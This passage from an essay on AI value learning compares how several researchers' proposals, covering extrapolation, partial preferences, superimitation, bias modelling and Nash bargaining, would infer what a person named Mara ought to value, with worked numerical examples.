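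Mara's tendency to side with the last argument she hears illustrates Ku's worry. In the simulated room, she might notice the bias early and program her computer to present every argument in several orders. But she might never notice it, or she might finish the task just after reading an unusually clever argument against music. Extra time would give her more chances to correct the bias, but it could also mislead her more often.

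Ku's reply is less decisive than it sounds, because her final specification also simulates continuations of a person, though it weights them to limit the influence of bias. The weighting is an improvement if the weights are accurate, but otherwise it adds a source of error that the simulated Mara has no chance to correct.

The commenter's worry is also hard to dismiss. Suppose Smith is right that fully rational people would all want the same things for Mara, and Ku is wrong to tie what Mara ought to value to standards that Mara might not share with anyone else. Christiano's simulated Mara could read both and decide that Smith had the better argument, but an AI with Ku's definition built in would go on applying it. Ku acknowledged that a definition like hers might be brittle, and said that ideally the AI would start with a theory that could revise itself into the correct one. But such a theory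 would need a way of recognising a better one, and it's hard to see what that could be except good philosophical reasoning. Ku would have to specify that reasoning, whereas Christiano leaves it to a person with known weaknesses.

### Staying close to the person's present values

Armstrong distrusts any method that tests only whether a person who held the final values would approve of them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that a person's values could drift arbitrarily far before they passed this test. He wants the final values to be both consistent and not too far from the person's original values.

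Armstrong starts from *partial preferences*. Someone going to a film might imagine going alone, then imagine going with a friend, and judge that the second would be better. Their mental model includes little besides the film and the friend, so the judgement is narrow, but it's clear which option they favour. Armstrong chooses to count such judgements as the person's preferences. This is one of the normative assumptions that he and Mindermann showed we need, and it draws on what happens inside the person's head as well as on behaviour.

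At any given time, a person has made only a few of these judgements, so Armstrong also considers what they would say in reply to short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long conversation could create new preferences. He gives less weight to judgements about very unfamiliar situations, where people's concepts may no longer apply. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they falsely believe it would make them happy and respected, he keeps the preferences for happiness and respect and drops the preference for the date.

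A person's preferences about their own preferences then adjust the weights. Suppose Mara's preference for an evening with music has a weight of 6, and her preference for rest when she's tired has a weight of 7. If her wish to care more about practising raises the first weight by 30%, it becomes 7.8 and she should practise. If the wish raises it by only 10%, it becomes 6.6 and she should rest. Armstrong accepts this, since he doesn't think a vague higher-order wish should overrule a strong first-order preference. He can therefore answer Watson's question of why a desire about desires should take priority by saying that it often shouldn't. Ku gives a person's standards more authority, but she also sets stricter conditions for a mental state to count as a standard.

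Armstrong adds up a person's preferences about the world, but combines their preferences about their own identity more cautiously because he thinks these are more fragile. Suppose Mara wants to be a musician and a good daughter, and rates three plans by how well they satisfy each wish.

| Plan | Being a musician | Being a good daughter | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the distant conservatory | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
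| Stay and give up music | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Study part-time near home | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The sum is higher for either extreme than for the compromise. A rule based mainly on the lower score favours the compromise, because neither identity does very badly under it. Armstrong suggests a smoothed version of this rule as the default, and lets a person's views about how to combine preferences override it.

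So some of the standards here are the person's and some are Armstrong's, as he acknowledges. He thinks no single way of combining preferences is correct, so he aims for an adequate result and requires the procedure to always reach one. If a small change to the procedure led to disaster, he would conclude that the whole approach had gone wrong.

That is a sensible aim for an engineer, but it is less useful if we want to know what Mara *ought* to value. One version of the procedure might lead her to the conservatory and another to the part-time course. Neither would be a disaster, but they can't both be what she ought to choose. Ku at least intends her definition to identify the right answer, although she doesn't specify its weights, and different weights can also give different answers.

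The short questions also leave out a kind of thinking people sometimes need. One commenter on Armstrong's proposal said that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. He suggested that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that we should try to understand how they do it. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet solve this problem, but he placed it in an earlier stage of his proposal, where he works out what a person's concepts refer to. Ku's continuations can spend years on the question, but they may be different people by the end.

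### Finding the goal that a program pursues

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, identifies a person's goal by how much better than chance they achieve it. In her first version, PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), the AI would look for agents that could have prevented it from existing, work out which of them were its human users, and pursue the users' goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she calls a later version *physicalist superimitation*, since renamed computational superimitation, because the AI pursues the same goals as a person but achieves them considerably better.

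Kosoy treats a person as a program. *PreDCA*, another writer's account of a talk she gave, states her rule for inferring the program's utility function *U*:

P(*U*) ∝ 2^(−*K*(*U*)) / *p*(*U*)

*K*(*U*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function, and *p*(*U*) is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well by *U* as the program's own policy. A utility function is therefore more probable if it has a short description and if few random policies would do as well by it as the program's own policy does.

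Suppose someone takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket of fruit and vegetables. They may want red things, or exactly those four items in that order. The basket always offers 16 kinds of item, four of them red, and a random policy picks each kind with equal probability.

| Utility function | Length in bits | Chance of doing as well at random | Relative probability |
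|---|---|---|---|
| Take red things | 5 | (1/4)⁴ = 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁵ / 2⁻⁸ = 8 |
| Take these four items in this order | 16 | (1/16)⁴ = 2⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻¹⁶ / 2⁻¹⁶ = 1 |

The list fits the choices perfectly, but naming each item takes four bits, which cancels what the list gains by fitting. If the person takes four more red things, the first figure rises to 2,048 and the second stays at 1.

A reader of *PreDCA* pointed out that this protection fails for long lives, because a person may make more choices than there are bits in a description of their brain. The goal "act exactly as this brain would" takes only about as many bits as that description, while the chance that random choices would match the brain shrinks with every choice. This made-to-order goal therefore eventually outranks the others. The remedy is to make simpler policies more likely when choosing one at random. If the brain's policy takes a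 million bits to describe, a random policy then matches it with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, however many choices the person makes. The made-to-order goal also takes about a million bits, so its length cancels out the improbability of a match.

Kosoy therefore does better on this point than Oesterheld, whose made-to-order goal scored nearly the same as the goal of piano music. She can also reject the sign-flipped reading, on which Mara hates practising. Nearly every random policy would avoid the piano more successfully than Mara does, so her behaviour gives that goal no support. This argument depends on the assumption that people pursue their goals better than chance, which seems fairly safe.

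Her tired evenings are harder. Suppose a random policy has the skill to play the piano as well as Mara with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the skill to find her favourite videos with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Suppose also that it switches between the two in step with her tiredness with probability 2⁻¹⁰. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Goal | Length in bits | Bits gained by beating chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
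| Piano music every evening | 20 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Piano music when rested, videos when tired | 50 | 1,110 | 1,060 |
| No piano music | 20 | About 0 | About −20 |

The second goal scores 80 bits better, so the rule leads to the greedy reading. Finding videos takes some skill, and under the rule, skilful, regular behaviour is evidence of a goal even if Mara regards it as a lapse.

Kosoy answers that we should explain irrational behaviour by limited resources, by errors that would disappear with enough learning, or by noise and other effects that aren't part of a person's cognitive algorithm. If tiredness is an outside effect on Mara's algorithm, her behaviour on tired evenings needn't reflect her goals. But the rule doesn't specify where the algorithm ends, so somebody has to decide. Kosoy also argues that people recognise their own irrationality, because learning about it makes them behave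 differently. The experiments on choice rules give this claim mixed support, since people corrected some of their violations but knowingly kept others.

Another reader of *PreDCA* objected that Kosoy finds the goals people have without extrapolating them. Suppose one utility function measures happiness by certain chemical states in the brain, and another measures the happiness people would care about if they were much wiser. An average person's behaviour promotes both about equally well, but the first is probably shorter, so Kosoy's rule favours it. An AI that maximised it might keep people's brains in vats. Ku's higher-order standards are meant to prevent this, but Kosoy's rule has no counterpart to them unless the goal already includes them.

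Superimitation also has an internal tension, which Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. We can presumably infer a program's utility function exactly only if the program pursues it almost perfectly, but then nobody can improve on the program. The less skilled Mara is at getting what she wants, the more she could gain from help and the harder it is to tell what would help her. Kosoy hopes to get around this problem by giving the AI advantages the person lacks, such as faster computation. Her conjecture about when a policy determines a unique utility function turned out to be false as stated, though other versions may be true.

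Kosoy answers the objection that humans don't have utility functions by comparing them to the sun's centre of mass. The sun has no exact centre of mass, since it isn't clear which particles belong to it, but astronomers can still use the idea. She thinks that asking which AI would be good for us already assumes that we have reasonably definite values. The comparison with the sun works well for most of what Mara wants, but less well for her tired evenings, because every sensible boundary puts the sun's centre in nearly the same place, while two sensible boundaries around Mara's algorithm can lead to opposite conclusions about the piano.

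### Learning values and weaknesses together

An interpreter can avoid the greedy reading by considering particular weaknesses as well as goals. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried this in 2016. One weakness in their models was *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue whatever is available immediately. A standard formula for it is:

present value = utility / (1 + *k* × delay)

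The number *k* measures impatience. Suppose scrolling is worth 6 to Mara now, and practising is worth 10 in an hour, when she can play the piece. If *k* is 0.5 when she's rested, practising has a present value of 10/1.5 = 6.7, so she practises. If *k* rises to 1 when she's tired, that value falls to 10/2 = 5, so she scrolls. Ten hours earlier, even with *k* at 1, practising would have seemed better, at 10/12 = 0.83 against 6/11 = 0.55. She therefore plans to practise but ends up scrolling, even though the utilities stay at 10 and 6.

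Evans and his colleagues applied such models to simulated people who, for example, set out for a vegetarian café and ended up in a doughnut shop they passed on the way. Their program could infer that someone preferred the café but gave in to temptation near the doughnut shop. Volunteers who saw the same choices also explained them as systematic departures from optimal behaviour. A program can therefore reach something like the natural reading of Mara if its designers specify which weaknesses to look for. This agreement doesn't show that the reading is correct, since the volunteers and the designers may share the same assumptions.

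In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn an agent's biases from data instead. They trained neural networks to imitate how biased simulated agents planned, and used the results to infer what the agents wanted. The programs still needed a starting assumption, such as that the agents were close to optimal or that their rewards were known in some tasks. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural networks planned less accurately than exact algorithms, and this hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. The researchers recommended a compromise between pure learning and built-in knowledge of human biases.

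Even a perfect model of Mara's impatience would cover only situations in which someone had watched her choose. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalization problem*. De Font-Reaulx has never had a chance to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he'd rather not have one there. We can be just as confident that a stranger wouldn't want one either, because a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone values, such as health.

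His solution is to infer some values from others. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and thinks a vaccine will help, we can infer that she values being vaccinated. We can also reason backwards from her vaccination to her wish to avoid flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value *r*(*o*) plus its effects on everything else the person cares about:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

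The impact of *o* on an outcome *x* is the expected value with respect to *x* if *o* happens, minus the expected value if *o* doesn't happen. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0. If she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 40% to 10%, its impact is (0.1 × −10) − (0.4 × −10) = +3. If she thinks she's already immune, its impact is 0.

De Font-Reaulx argues that a utility function can represent that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine *because* she values her health. A program that learned only that vaccination was rewarding couldn't predict that she'd also welcome some other protection against flu. Ku's account can accommodate this point. A decision algorithm includes credences and causal models as well as utilities, so it can represent why Mara wants piano lessons.

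His method could also provide evidence about Mara's tired evenings. If scrolling helps her keep up with friends she cares about, it fits the rest of her values. If it serves nothing else she wants and interferes with much that she does, it is more plausible that scrolling is a lapse. But she may value it for its own sake, which the formula can represent with a larger *r*. We also can't infer from her other values whether she prefers Bach to Chopin, if she likes each for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx is probably right that people's values are more predictable than a long list suggests, but the list of things they value intrinsically could still be long and untidy.

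He leaves it to philosophers to decide whether an AI should give people what they want or what they would want if they knew better. For example, someone may want to smoke only because they falsely believe it's harmless. Yudkowsky and Armstrong both correct for the false belief. Ku would keep the smoker's more basic values, such as staying healthy, and combine them with accurate credences.

### Combining different people's values

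All these methods need a way to handle disagreement if an AI is to serve more than one person. Yudkowsky would have it act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. This avoids imposing a contested goal on everyone, but holding back may favour one side. For example, if Mara wants to play and her neighbour wants silence, Mara gets her way when the AI does nothing.

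Ku applies a social welfare function to everybody's rational utility functions, so the problems with combining Mara's continuations arise again on a larger scale. Armstrong's *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers adding up people's utilities, weighted by intensity, and notes that many people want to influence what others do or experience. For example, some want to spread their religion or culture, and others want everyone to have basic human rights.

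Suppose playing the piano is worth 5 to Mara. Three people in her building think music is immoral, and each rates her playing at −2. If we add these values, the total is −1, so she should stop, even though none of them can hear it. We could exclude preferences about other people's lives, but then the wish that strangers have basic rights would also be excluded.

Affection causes trouble too. Suppose Mara's playing is worth 4 to Mara and 2 to her mother for their own sakes, and each also adds half of the other's total utility to her own. Their totals, *M* and *D*, must satisfy:

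*M* = 4 + 0.5*D* and *D* = 2 + 0.5*M*

The solution is *M* = 6.67 and *D* = 5.33, which add up to 12. Without their concern for each other, the sum would be 6. If the neighbour rates the playing at −7 and nobody cares about him, he would outweigh them when the sum is 6 but not when it is 12. People who love each other would therefore gain influence relative to everyone else.

Kosoy leaves groups of users as an exercise for the reader, but she says that an AI unsure which of several possible people is its user should use *Nash bargaining*. This method maximises the product of people's gains over what they would get if they failed to agree, so their utilities don't need to be on a common scale. In the next table, failing to agree is worth 0 to both Mara and her neighbour.

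| Arrangement | Mara | Neighbour | Sum | Product | Sum with Mara's numbers tripled | Product with Mara's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play all evening | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 31 | 30 |
| Play until eight | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 24 | 108 |

Tripling Mara's numbers reverses the ranking by sum but not the ranking by product, because every product triples. This gives the product an advantage over Ku's weighted average, which depended on how we scaled each continuation.

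The drawback is that the result now depends on what happens without an agreement. Suppose a third arrangement, playing until seven, is worth 4 to Mara and 8 to her neighbour. Its product is 32, so playing until eight still wins with 36. But if the building enforces silence whenever neighbours can't agree, and silence is worth 5 to the neighbour and 0 to Mara, the products of their gains are 4 × 3 = 12 for seven o'clock and 6 × 1 = 6 for eight, so the earlier time wins. Neighbours can find out their building's rules. Ku could apply Nash bargaining to Mara's continuations, but it's unclear what happens when several people who will never exist fail to agree.

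The product can also rank a coin flip above both of its possible results. If one option gives Mara 10 and her neighbour 0, and another does the reverse, each has a product of 0. A fair coin flip between them gives each person an expected 5, for a product of 25. Preferring the coin flip may be fairer, but it violates the ordinary expected utility rule for the group, which Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities assumes.

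### What each method implies for Mara

The methods can disagree about Mara's tired evenings even when they start from the same facts about her.

| Method | Starting point | Source of the standard | Result for tired evenings | Where there is no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ku | Her brain's decision algorithm | Her own higher-order standards | Value practising, if her standards favour it | Her standards conflict or don't cover the case |
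| Yudkowsky | Her present wishes | More knowledge, arguments and self-knowledge for everyone | Practise, if that is what self-control would serve | Which part of her should control the rest |
| Christiano | A simulation of the whole of Mara | Whatever she relies on while deliberating | Whatever she writes down | She never finishes |
| Armstrong | Her judgements within small mental models | Default rules that she can partly override | Practise at weights of 7.8 and 7, rest at 6.6 and 7 | Which of several adequate syntheses is right |
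| Kosoy | The program she runs and the policy it follows | Success beyond chance at a simple goal | Scroll, unless tiredness lies outside the program | Several goals fit her policy about equally well |
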